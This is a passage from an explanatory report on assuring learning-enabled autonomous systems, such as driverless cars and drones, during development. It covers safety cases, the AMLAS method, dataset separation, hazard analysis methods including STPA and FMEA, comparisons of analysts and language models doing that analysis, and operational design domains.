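# Assuring learning-enabled autonomous systems during development: operating domains, training data, training methods and hazard analysis

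## What is assured before deployment, and how a safety case uses evidence

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without continuous human control and has at least one component that learned its behaviour from data. Examples include driverless cars and some drones, robots and aircraft functions. The learned component might be an object detector that finds pedestrians in camera images, or a control policy that chooses steering commands. Assurance means giving others, such as a regulator or a company's board, good reason to believe that the machine is safe enough to use. Much of this work happens before deployment, while developers are analysing hazards, writing requirements, collecting data and training models.

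The learned component is usually one part of a processing chain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) describes a typical chain for a car. A camera produces frames, and ordinary software cleans and resizes them. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in each frame and labels them, a database tracks those objects over time, and a decision component controls the brakes, accelerator and steering. A wrong label causes harm only through its effect on later components, which sometimes catch the mistake.

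### Why tracing requirements to code stops working

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code, so an assessor can start from any requirement and find the lines that meet it. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes how these links become outdated unnoticed as requirements, code and tests change in separate tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes classical safety arguments as relying on precise specifications and on components that engineers understand and that give the same output for the same input.

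To train a detector, developers instead collect pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f gives the right label for every image, and they search for a function h that approximates it. They do this by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far h's outputs are from the labels. Nobody writes f down. One high-definition frame holds more than six million numbers, and no engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of them, which is why the team uses learning. Engineers can trace the ordinary code that remains, but the same code would run a detector that finds every pedestrian or one that misses them all. The two detectors differ in their parameters, which come from the data.

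The data therefore takes the place of a detailed specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) notes that people in machine learning tend to see this as an advantage, since they can leave the requirements implicit. It is a problem for safety because accidents are rare and the data contains few examples of them. Learned models are also harder to repair. When a test fails, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code, but the developers of a learned model often have to guess what data is missing and train again.

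According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the features peculiar to learned software. The paper cites proposals to adapt ISO 26262, the main such standard for road vehicles. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800, deal with AI directly.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators and standards in nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. The format suits learned components because it does not depend on every requirement having a corresponding line of code. Developers must, however, write down what they claim and why they think their evidence supports it.

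Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines its elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution points to an item of evidence. Context fixes the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run from a claim to its context and assumptions. No chain of support may loop back on itself.

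Here is a small goal structure for a pedestrian detector. The requirement and the figure of 0.93 come from illustrative examples in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | rectangle | The detector satisfies its safety requirement in the defined environment |
| Context C1 | rounded box | The requirement: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
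| Context C2 | rounded box | A description of the roads, light and weather in which the car will drive |
| Assumption A1 | oval marked A | The hazard analysis of the whole car gave the detector the right requirement |
| Strategy S1 | parallelogram | Translate the requirement into measurable ones, then argue over each |
| Goal G2 | rectangle | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original |
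| Goal G3 | rectangle | The detector identifies people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Goal G4 | rectangle | It does so across the expected range of light and whatever the person's pose |
| Solutions Sn1 to Sn3 | circles | Expert review (for G2); test results (for G3); tests with varied light and pose (for G4) |

According to the diagram, G1 is true if G2, G3 and G4 are true. The diagram is mainly meant to make it easy for readers to disagree with that argument. They can't tell from the diagram alone whether 0.93 is enough, because that depends on how many frames the car captures of each pedestrian and on whether the misses come one at a time or in runs. A1 also deserves suspicion, since everything beneath G1 also assumes it. If the hazard analysts forgot about people in wheelchairs, the car could pass every test below G1 and still be dangerous. SCSC says plainly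 that putting an argument into the notation does not make it true.

### From hazards to an integrated component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component. Each stage has a GSN pattern that developers fill in with what the stage produced.

Hazard analysis comes before AMLAS and is not part of it. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm when external conditions are bad enough. Safety engineers analyse the whole vehicle for hazards, for example with STPA, a technique that treats safety as a control problem. They then write the system safety requirements, including a level of acceptable risk, that AMLAS starts from.

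Stage 1, scoping, determines how much the system relies on the learned component for safety. If radar and conventional software can also detect a person ahead, the detector may have a less demanding requirement. A human supervisor may also make the requirement less demanding, though Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers must then allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust the machine too much. The stage produces the component's safety requirements, in plain terms that would apply equally to a component built without machine learning.

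In stage 2, developers turn these into requirements they can measure on a model. For example, "in their correct position" might become a requirement that the detector's box be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which is the ability to keep performing when inputs vary within stated limits. Domain experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe the results. Stage 2 produces the machine-learning safety requirements and a record of the review or simulation.

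In Stage 3, developers set requirements for the data under four headings: relevance to the operating environment, completeness across its conditions, accuracy of the labels, and balance between classes. They justify these requirements in a report, then collect or synthesise three datasets, log their decisions, and check the datasets against the requirements. The worked example in Paterson and colleagues, a stop-sign detector, follows one requirement through these steps.

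Training, stage 4, usually produces many candidate models. The team picks one by weighing, for instance, missed pedestrians against false alarms that would make the car brake unnecessarily. The outputs are the chosen model, its internal test results and a development log that gives the reasons for each choice. In stage 5, verification, people independent of the development team test the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen. They may also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has a stated property. The outputs are the verification results and a log that explains the tests and how the team kept the test data from leaking to the developers.

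Stage 6 puts the model into the vehicle, which can change its behaviour. For example, the onboard computer may need a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters at lower precision, which may make the model perform worse. Paterson and colleagues therefore have developers record their assumptions about hardware, sensors, libraries and expected inputs, check the real platform against that record, and rerun the verification tests on it. This stage produces the assumptions log, a validation report on the platform and the integration test results.

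The stages are iterative, so a failure in verification may send the team back for more data or back to the requirements. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the method chiefly addresses supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples before it enters service. They list as open questions how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the four data headings from a safety point of view. Their paper explains the method through an illustration but offers no evidence that systems assured in this way have fewer accidents.

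### Why there are three datasets

Developers use development data to train and tune a model. It includes what machine-learning practitioners call the validation set, a confusing name because validation usually means something else in this field. Developers use internal test data to compare candidate models. They have no access to verification data until they have declared a model fit for release.

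The first separation guards against overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training examples and so scores very well on them but badly on new ones.

The second is less obvious. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates, each with a true miss rate of 5% for pedestrians, and tests them on the same 1,000 images of pedestrians. The measured miss rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 3.7% on average. The team would pick that model and believe the figure, although the model is no better than the other 19. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the bias is smaller in practice, but the chosen model's measured miss rate still tends to be too low. The team can correct this only by testing the model on data that played no part in the choice.

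Hawkins and colleagues give another reason for hiding the verification data from developers. Developers who know that a particular image causes a failure can always find a model that handles it but may still fail on every similar image. Hiding the data forces them to address the whole class of failure. How strict the separation should be depends on the stakes. For a medical system, it might mean using images from different hospitals or verifiers from another organisation.

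Repeated rounds of development and verification make the verification data less independent. When verifiers report that the detector failed on half-hidden pedestrians in fog, the developers learn something about the data withheld from them, so a later pass on the same images is weaker evidence. Fresh verification data would restore the independence but add cost.

Verification data also differs in its make-up, because its collectors look for realistic ways to make the model fail and deliberately over-represent fog, low light and unusual combinations of the two. This helps find faults, but the failure rate on this data does not estimate the failure rate on the road unless the results are reweighted by how often each condition occurs in service.

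### Safety, accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If 100 of 10,000 frames show a pedestrian at night, a detector that misses all 100 and gets everything else right is 99% accurate. A detector whose only errors are 300 harmless mistakes about parked cars is safer, but it is only 97% accurate.

If an error of type k has probability p(k) and causes harm c(k) on average, accuracy is 1 − Σp(k) and expected harm is Σp(k)c(k). Accuracy and expected harm rank models in the same order only in special cases, such as when every error does equal harm. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 may kill somebody, while misreading it as 30 is only a nuisance. Studying the model is not enough to find c(k), because the harm also depends on the brakes, the traffic and whatever else is monitoring the road. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues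 (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the wider point that uncertainty and meaning can get lost at each boundary between perception, planning and action. A strong benchmark score for one model therefore does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

Reliability is also a distinct property. It is how dependably something performs its specified function over time. A component can be reliable in an unsafe system. Ariane 5 reused inertial navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On the first launch, in 1996, the new rocket's flight path produced a value too large for that software to handle, and the rocket was lost. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. For example, a sensor that often drops out may do no harm because a second sensor provides the data instead.

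### What has to wait for service

Before deployment, developers can show that the component met its stated requirements on stated data, that the onboard platform matches their assumptions, and that the design addresses each known hazard. They can also predict the remaining risk, but they generally cannot demonstrate a very low rate of serious accidents by test driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated the distances required, and *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces its figures. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

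Even those miles might not count as evidence of safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists ways a road-testing campaign can give misleading results: the developer changes the software halfway through, or the cars drive mostly easy miles and skip the risky conditions they will meet later.

The decision to deploy therefore rests on a forecast. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo treats safety first as a property that emerges from development, then as an acceptable prediction, and after deployment as a confidence that grows. Waymo (2025) judges readiness by twelve criteria of its own and says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

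Some claims need evidence from service because they concern the forecast itself. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses monitoring to detect both responses that differ from what the approved system should do and scenarios that nobody had listed. Unlisted scenarios can reveal gaps in the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues report that an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, assured with AMLAS, produced hazardous conditions in use that its designers had not identified. In one case, the system gave a correct positive result but under-annotated the map of the tissue, which a test of classification accuracy would have counted as a success.

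For any item of evidence in a safety case, a reviewer can ask what it would show if its producers had done the work perfectly, and which assumption the evidence cannot test. A perfect verification test, for example, would show how the model performs under the conditions in the verification data. It could not show that those conditions match the ones the car will meet, because the people who chose them worked from the same description of the world as everyone else on the project. These two questions apply in turn to experts' hazard analyses, specifications of the operating domain and the data, audits of datasets and interviews with engineers, experiments on training methods, statistical bounds and formal proofs, published safety cases, and failures in service.

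## Hazard analysis at design time

The goal structure for the pedestrian detector relied on the assumption that somebody had analysed the whole car for hazards and given the detector the right requirement. Analysts usually start that work before there is a model to test, and often before there is any data. They work from a description of the design and ask how the machine could hurt people. With the older methods, they mostly look for parts that could fail. This suits pumps and relays better than learned components, which can cause an accident while running exactly as built.

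### Failing parts and guide words

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. Analysts list each component's purpose and the ways it could fail, then trace each failure to its causes and its effect on the whole system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection during development, then multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number. A software defect that blocks the switch from automatic to manual braking got 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the joint highest of 21 entries.

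Multiplying the scores can push serious failures down the list. An attacker impersonating a sensor got the top severity score, but the analyst thought this very unlikely, so the product was only 15. A failed warning display, with a severity of 3, got 18. Failed object detection also got 18, and the table lists a software defect or a failed device as the possible cause. That would not help much with a learned detector, which can miss a pedestrian even when the code and the camera both work correctly. An analyst can add "misses a pedestrian" as a failure mode, but FMEA offers little help in working out when it would happen.

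Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an accident down through the combinations of events that could cause it, with the events linked by AND and OR. This lets analysts record that two faults are dangerous only together, which is hard to do in an FMEA table because it covers one cause at a time.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of about six people goes through the design and uses guide words to imagine departures from what should happen. The method grew up in chemical plants, where the words might be "no", "more" or "reverse" and the subject might be the flow in a pipe. SHARD, a version for computer-based systems, has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Suppose a team applies them to the message that carries a pedestrian detector's boxes to the tracking software:

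- **Omission:** there is no box for a person who is there.
- **Commission:** there is a box where nobody is standing.
- **Early:** the box arrives before the tracker has finished with the previous frame, and the tracker attaches it to the wrong one.
- **Late:** the box is correct but arrives when the car can no longer stop.
- **Value:** the box is in the wrong place.

All of these deviations can occur without anything breaking. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used SHARD together with STPA on a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system. They warn that SHARD's findings are only as reliable as the match between the design and the finished product. That match is hard to judge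 in advance for a learned component, because much of its behaviour is not determined until training ends.

### STPA on automatic emergency braking

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT. In her account, accidents happen when a controller, which may be a person or software, fails to keep a process within safe limits. The example below applies STPA to automatic emergency braking. The control structure roughly follows the system Sulaman and colleagues analysed, but here the object detector is learned.

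Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that nobody wants. Here they might be death or injury (L1) and damage to vehicles or property (L2). Then they identify hazards, which must be states of the system itself. Fog is not a hazard in this sense, and neither is a broken camera. Two hazards for the braking system are:

- **H1:** the car is approaching something in its path and can no longer stop in time. This can lead to L1 and L2.
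- **H2:** the car is slowing so sharply that the vehicle behind cannot avoid it. This can also lead to L1 and L2.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the car must always be able to stop before reaching an object in its path".

The analysts then draw the control structure. The collision controller takes data from the object detector and the vehicle's own sensors, estimates the probability of a collision, and sends commands to the warning light, the brake controller and the engine torque controller. The driver is also a controller, and can brake or override the system. The feedback consists of wheel speed, brake pressure and new camera frames. Each controller needs a process model, which is its current data or assumptions about the state of what it controls. The collision controller's process model includes the position and speed of objects ahead, and nearly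 all of that information comes from the detector.

For every control action in the diagram, analysts ask whether any of four types of error could lead to a hazard. The table shows this analysis for the command to brake.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted | H1 |
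| Given | The controller commands full braking when the path is clear and a lorry is close behind | H2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller commands braking when the remaining distance is already shorter than the stopping distance | H1 |
| Too long or too short | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | H1 |

Each entry names a controller, an action, a type of error and a context. The context matters because the same command can be right in one situation and deadly in another. Analysts can also disagree about severity. Sulaman and colleagues rated unnecessary automatic braking as moderate, but others might well call it catastrophic when a loaded lorry is ten metres behind on a motorway.

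Analysts then identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. For example, the controller may fail to command braking because the detector missed a pedestrian half hidden by a van at dusk, or because the detector found her in only one frame and the tracker discarded the detection as noise. Analysts also look for cases in which a correct command has no effect, for instance because the message arrives late or the road is icy.

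Finally, analysts turn the scenarios into requirements. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), its brakes can decelerate it at 8 m/s², and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Braking takes v²/2a, or about 12 metres. The car covers the other 8 metres in 0.57 seconds. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build pressure, the detector, tracker and controller have about 0.37 seconds between them, or 11 frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. The detector therefore needs a limit on the number of consecutive frames in which it can miss the same person. The accuracy requirement of 0.93 in the earlier goal structure does not set this limit.

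### Triggering conditions

The pedestrian at dusk exposes a weakness in the detector, although nothing has broken. Engineers call such circumstances triggering conditions. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 does not cover them because it deals with malfunctions. Its companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that come from an inadequate specification or from limits on what the system can do. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for low-speed self-driving vehicles, contains one analysis for malfunctions and another for these other causes.

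Analysts can search for triggering conditions by going around the control loop and asking what each element does badly. Cameras struggle with large differences in brightness, so low sun and tunnel exits are candidates. Metal reflects radar strongly, so bridges and drain covers are too. A detector tends to perform poorly on whatever was rare in its training data, perhaps people in wheelchairs or people carrying furniture. Brakes need friction, which wet leaves reduce. Analysts then consider combinations, since a detector may cope with rain and darkness separately but not with headlights reflected in a wet road at night.

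This search helps data collectors, who learn from each condition what to film or simulate and why. It works best for weaknesses that engineers already understand. A learned component's weaknesses depend partly on its training, so the team has to repeat the search once a model exists, when it can use experiments as well as reasoning.

### Adding development to the control structure

Most people use STPA to analyse a machine in operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed how researchers had applied it to systems with learned components. Of the 144 papers found in the search, 31 really combined the two subjects. All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development. This omission is strange because decisions made during development can cause failures in operation. A detector may miss wheelchair users, for example, because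 nobody collected pictures of them months before the car reached the road.

Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds developers and their decisions to the control structure. It also divides the learned model into layers and treats each one as a function that could go wrong. They demonstrate it on emergency braking that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Here a neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. Developers design the reward and choose the training settings, so DeepSTPA treats an incomplete reward function or the wrong settings as an unsafe control action by the developers, just as a missing brake command is an unsafe control action by the controller. For supervised learning, the analysis would cover data preparation instead of the reward and the simulated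 scenarios.

The case for including these decisions is strong, since an analyst who leaves developers out of the diagram won't consider what happens if they design the reward badly. The layer-level results are less convincing. One entry is that a filter in the network covers too large an area or moves in steps that are too big, and so picks up too little information. That may well happen, but the analysis cannot determine how large is too large, so the team would need an experiment to find out. The resulting requirements include balancing exploration (trying new actions) and exploitation (repeating ones that worked). Almost any reinforcement learning team could claim to do this, so an assessor would struggle to find a project that fails the requirement.

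Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. Their evidence is a table in which they rate STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and their own method "comprehensively", with DeepSTPA taking more time and effort. They reason that modelling more control actions yields more unsafe control actions. This is true, but most of the entries in a longer list may not matter. Nobody applied the two methods independently to the same system or checked whether the extra entries corresponded to real failures.

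### A simulated drone in wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a control policy that has already learned to fly a drone from take-off to landing. Engineers cannot find a separate obstacle-avoidance module inside the policy, so they divide the mission by time into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They then test the policy on each phase while varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays, which is in effect an experimental search for triggering conditions.

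The example is a small simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. Under the operating requirements, it must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and the first hazard on the list is a breach of this limit. The researchers trained the policy for 20 million time steps, then flew it past a single tree 20 times in each of several wind conditions. It succeeded every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

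They conclude from this that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. Their evidence doesn't support that limit. A rate of 95% means 19 successes in 20 flights, which gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of about 78%. The data are therefore compatible with a drone that fails more than one flight in five. Even 20 successes out of 20 would give a lower bound of only 86%. They also didn't test any wind speed between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so nobody knows where performance starts to drop sharply.

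A less conspicuous but more worrying result is that the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, where its success rate was 100%. The drone did not crash, but the hazard had occurred by the paper's definition. The researchers count these flights as successes because they ended in the right place. The hazard analysis was useful here because it identified distance as important in advance, which an ordinary score would not have done. But it only helps if the team treats a breach of that distance as a reason not to deploy.

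They respond by adding training stages with increasing wind, each of 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, a limit that other researchers write into training as a constraint. The paper shows a plausible way to get from a hazard to a change in training, but it does not report how the retrained drone performed, so it gives no evidence that the change made the drone safer. It also does not compare the analysis with ordinary testing, and any team that thought to fly the drone in wind would have found the same weakness.

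### Which method finds more

Few studies compare hazard analysis methods, and most of them involve conventional systems. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports one of the few controlled experiments. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, analysed three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

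| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students found the most requirements with STPA. They found 36% more than with FMEA and took 23% longer, so the extra time does not fully explain the difference. But the figures for each method rest on three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were also not neutral, having built a software tool for STPA. The shares are more interesting than the ranking, because even with the best method the students missed more than half of all requirements. "All requirements" here means those they found with at least one of the three methods, so the true total could be higher.

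The FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues was part of a comparison with STPA. One of them had already analysed the collision avoidance system with STPA, and another analysed it with FMEA without looking at the earlier results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. (They use "hazard" more broadly than the STPA definition above, to include component faults.) They report 13 in common, but their matching table pairs two of the STPA hazards with two FMEA entries each, so only 11 of the 30 distinct hazards appear in both analyses. They conclude that the methods give similar results, which seems too strong given how much the lists differ. Because only one analyst used each method, we can't tell whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts.

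The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. The FMEA analyst found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, including 11 of the 22 on the STPA list. If the FMEA analyst also found half of all hazards, the total is about 38, and both analysts missed about eight. This assumes that the two searches were independent and that all hazards were equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everybody, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes hazards that neither analyst could have found, perhaps because the documents they shared did not mention them.

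Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system has little human input. Yet it warns a driver, waits for a response and can hand back control of the brakes. A driver who has learned to rely on the system might stop watching the road, which seems an obvious hazard of this kind.

Sun, Li and Zio (2021) compared four hazard analysis methods for emergency braking in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*. (FRAM looks for ordinary variations in several functions that combine to cause trouble.) They judged the methods with a framework for studying why people accept new technology. This can help a company choose a method that its engineers will use, but acceptance doesn't show what share of real hazards a method finds. Sun, Li and Zio also discussed combining methods, which makes sense because a single analysis can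 miss many hazards.

### How far analysts agree

A safety case that relies on one team's hazard analysis has a problem if another competent team would analyse the same system and reach different results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) gives one reason to expect such differences with STPA. Analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, and the rest of the analysis depends on the structure they draw. The paper suggests that fixed modelling steps should reduce the variation, but does not test this with independent analysts.

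Better evidence exists on how experts rate hazards that have already been found. Under ISO 26262, experts give each hazardous event a class for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure to the situation (E1 to E4), and for how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A table converts these classes into a safety integrity level, and its results match the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, which means that the standard imposes no special requirements. At the higher totals, a disagreement of one class about one factor changes the level, and with it the amount of testing that the standard recommends.

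Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, asked 12 people with experience of automotive functional safety to rate two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking for no reason. The participants worked in three groups, which swapped members between some rounds. In the second round, two groups rated the collision as level C, which would have led to strict development requirements for the pod. The third rated it QM, three levels lower, which would have led to no requirements from the standard.

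The researchers then gave everyone rules for severity and controllability, with numerical thresholds for speed and distance. In the next round, all three groups still gave different levels for both events. In the last round, they agreed on level A for unnecessary braking, although they still disagreed about its severity, and their levels for the collision remained up to two apart. The researchers had not written rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings. Rules seem to help a little, but experts also interpret them differently. The experiment was small, and the groups only rated two given events, so it does not show how much their lists would have differed if they had searched for hazards themselves.

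### Language models as analysts

STPA is slow and repetitive, so it is tempting to give the work to a language model. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them list 145 losses for 20 groups of people and then 1,159 hazards, which it merged into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

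Some of the 50 are good, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Others describe missing features rather than states that lead to harm, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance. Hong and colleagues did not compare the list with one by experienced analysts, so the experiment shows that a model can produce many candidates with little effort, but not how many real hazards it missed. A hiking app is also very different from an autonomous vehicle, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

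*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic tool, in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

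Tetteh and colleagues describe this as completeness "by construction". It prevents the gaps that occur when people get tired and skip cells in a large table. However, the table covers only the control structure that the model proposed. If the model omits the technician who recalibrates the camera after a windscreen replacement, the table will have no cells for the technician's mistakes but will look just as complete.

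The paper also shows how hard it is to measure agreement. The tool counted two entries as a match if they shared enough words. Comparing entries by meaning matched a further 43 to 61 percentage points of the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. In the main test, the tool analysed its own design, and the researchers checked whether it recovered the 29 principles that govern it. A pair of Claude models recovered 26, and a weaker pair 15. In an early run, the tool seemed to cover all the principles it was looking for, but this result disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with fixed settings. The choice of model therefore matters, but the test does not measure how many hazards the tool would find in a car or drone.

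Testing that directly would require expert judgement. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two experienced STPA analysts classified every word of a model's answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. The main analysis excluded any word that one analyst thought correct and useful and the other thought incorrect, which removed the sharpest disagreements about whether the model was right. Even careful grading of a model's answers doesn't show which hazards it left out. To find those, researchers would need to test the model on a system with known hazards, ideally including some that were discovered only after an accident.

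### What a safety case can take from the analysis

A good hazard analysis gives a safety case its requirements and the reasons for them, even if it misses some hazards. In the braking example, a reviewer can trace the limit on missed frames to the late brake command, then to the car that can no longer stop, and then to a death. If somebody later proposes a slower camera, the team can see which calculation to redo. The analysis also gives the data team reasons to look for particular cases, such as half-hidden pedestrians at dusk, and lets a reviewer ask for those cases specifically.

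A claim that the list is complete is much harder to support. The STPA handbook treats the four types of unsafe control action as exhaustive, which is plausible, since a command can only be absent, present, mistimed or of the wrong duration. But analysts must also specify the context in which each action is unsafe, and there is no limit to the contexts a car may meet. The control structure is also somebody's description of the world. Even if analysts consider every controller and action in the diagram, they cannot tell from it whether someone is missing.

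If a second team works separately, draws its own control structure and finds few new hazards, that is some evidence that few remain. Agreement between the teams is much weaker evidence if the second team worked from the first team's diagram or used the same language model. Testing can reveal hazards that nobody thought of, as long as it includes conditions that aren't on the team's own list.

The safety case should therefore claim only that named people applied a named method to a stated version of the design, and that every hazard they found has either a requirement to address it or a reason for accepting the risk. A reviewer can check both claims. The developers should also state in advance what would make them reopen the analysis, such as a new type of road, a retrained model, or a near miss that fits none of their loss scenarios.

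## Specifying the operating domain

The claim in the pedestrian detector's goal structure was only that the detector met its requirement in the defined environment, so somebody has to define that environment. For road vehicles, engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions they designed the vehicle for, such as road types, weather, light and speed. The ODD limits what developers have to show. If it excludes snow, they don't need evidence that the car can drive in snow, but somebody has to keep the car off snowy roads.

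### The attribute hierarchy

Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, arranged these conditions in a hierarchy, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as PAS 1883. ISO (2023) drew on it for an international standard, ISO 34503. BSI withdrew the original in March 2025, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to using the ISO version. The hierarchy has three main branches:

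- **Scenery:** things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels, traffic lights and roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions:** weather, dust, smoke and light, as well as radio and satellite connections.
- **Dynamic elements:** other road users, animals and the vehicle itself, whose speed is an attribute.

Each branch divides further. Under scenery, for example, "drivable area" leads to "surface", then to "surface conditions", then to "icy". Engineers give each attribute a permitted value or range. Khastgir suggests bands for many of them, such as light rain (below 2.5 mm per hour), moderate rain (up to 7.6) and heavy rain (up to 50), or day (more than 2,000 lux) and night (less than 1 lux). Engineers can stop adding detail at any level of the hierarchy, but the vehicle must then handle everything beneath it. If they permit "vulnerable road users", the vehicle must handle horse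 riders and people on mobility scooters, even if the engineers were thinking only of pedestrians.

Separate ranges can't express a rule such as "motorways, but not in rain", so ISO 34503 also provides for exclusions and conditions. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which permit only what they list, from permissive ones, which permit everything they don't exclude. If the writer forgets to mention gravel roads, a restrictive definition prohibits driving on them, while a permissive one allows it.

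Plain language leaves room for mistakes. One of Khastgir's examples is the ODD for a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, which permitted wind of up to 15 m/s and rain of up to 10 mm per hour. Its checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", without saying how deep, and the written version allows both with no depth limit. Another example permits curves with a radius of less than 1/500 m, or two millimetres. The writer presumably meant bends with a radius of at least 500 metres.

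### Whole vehicles and learned components

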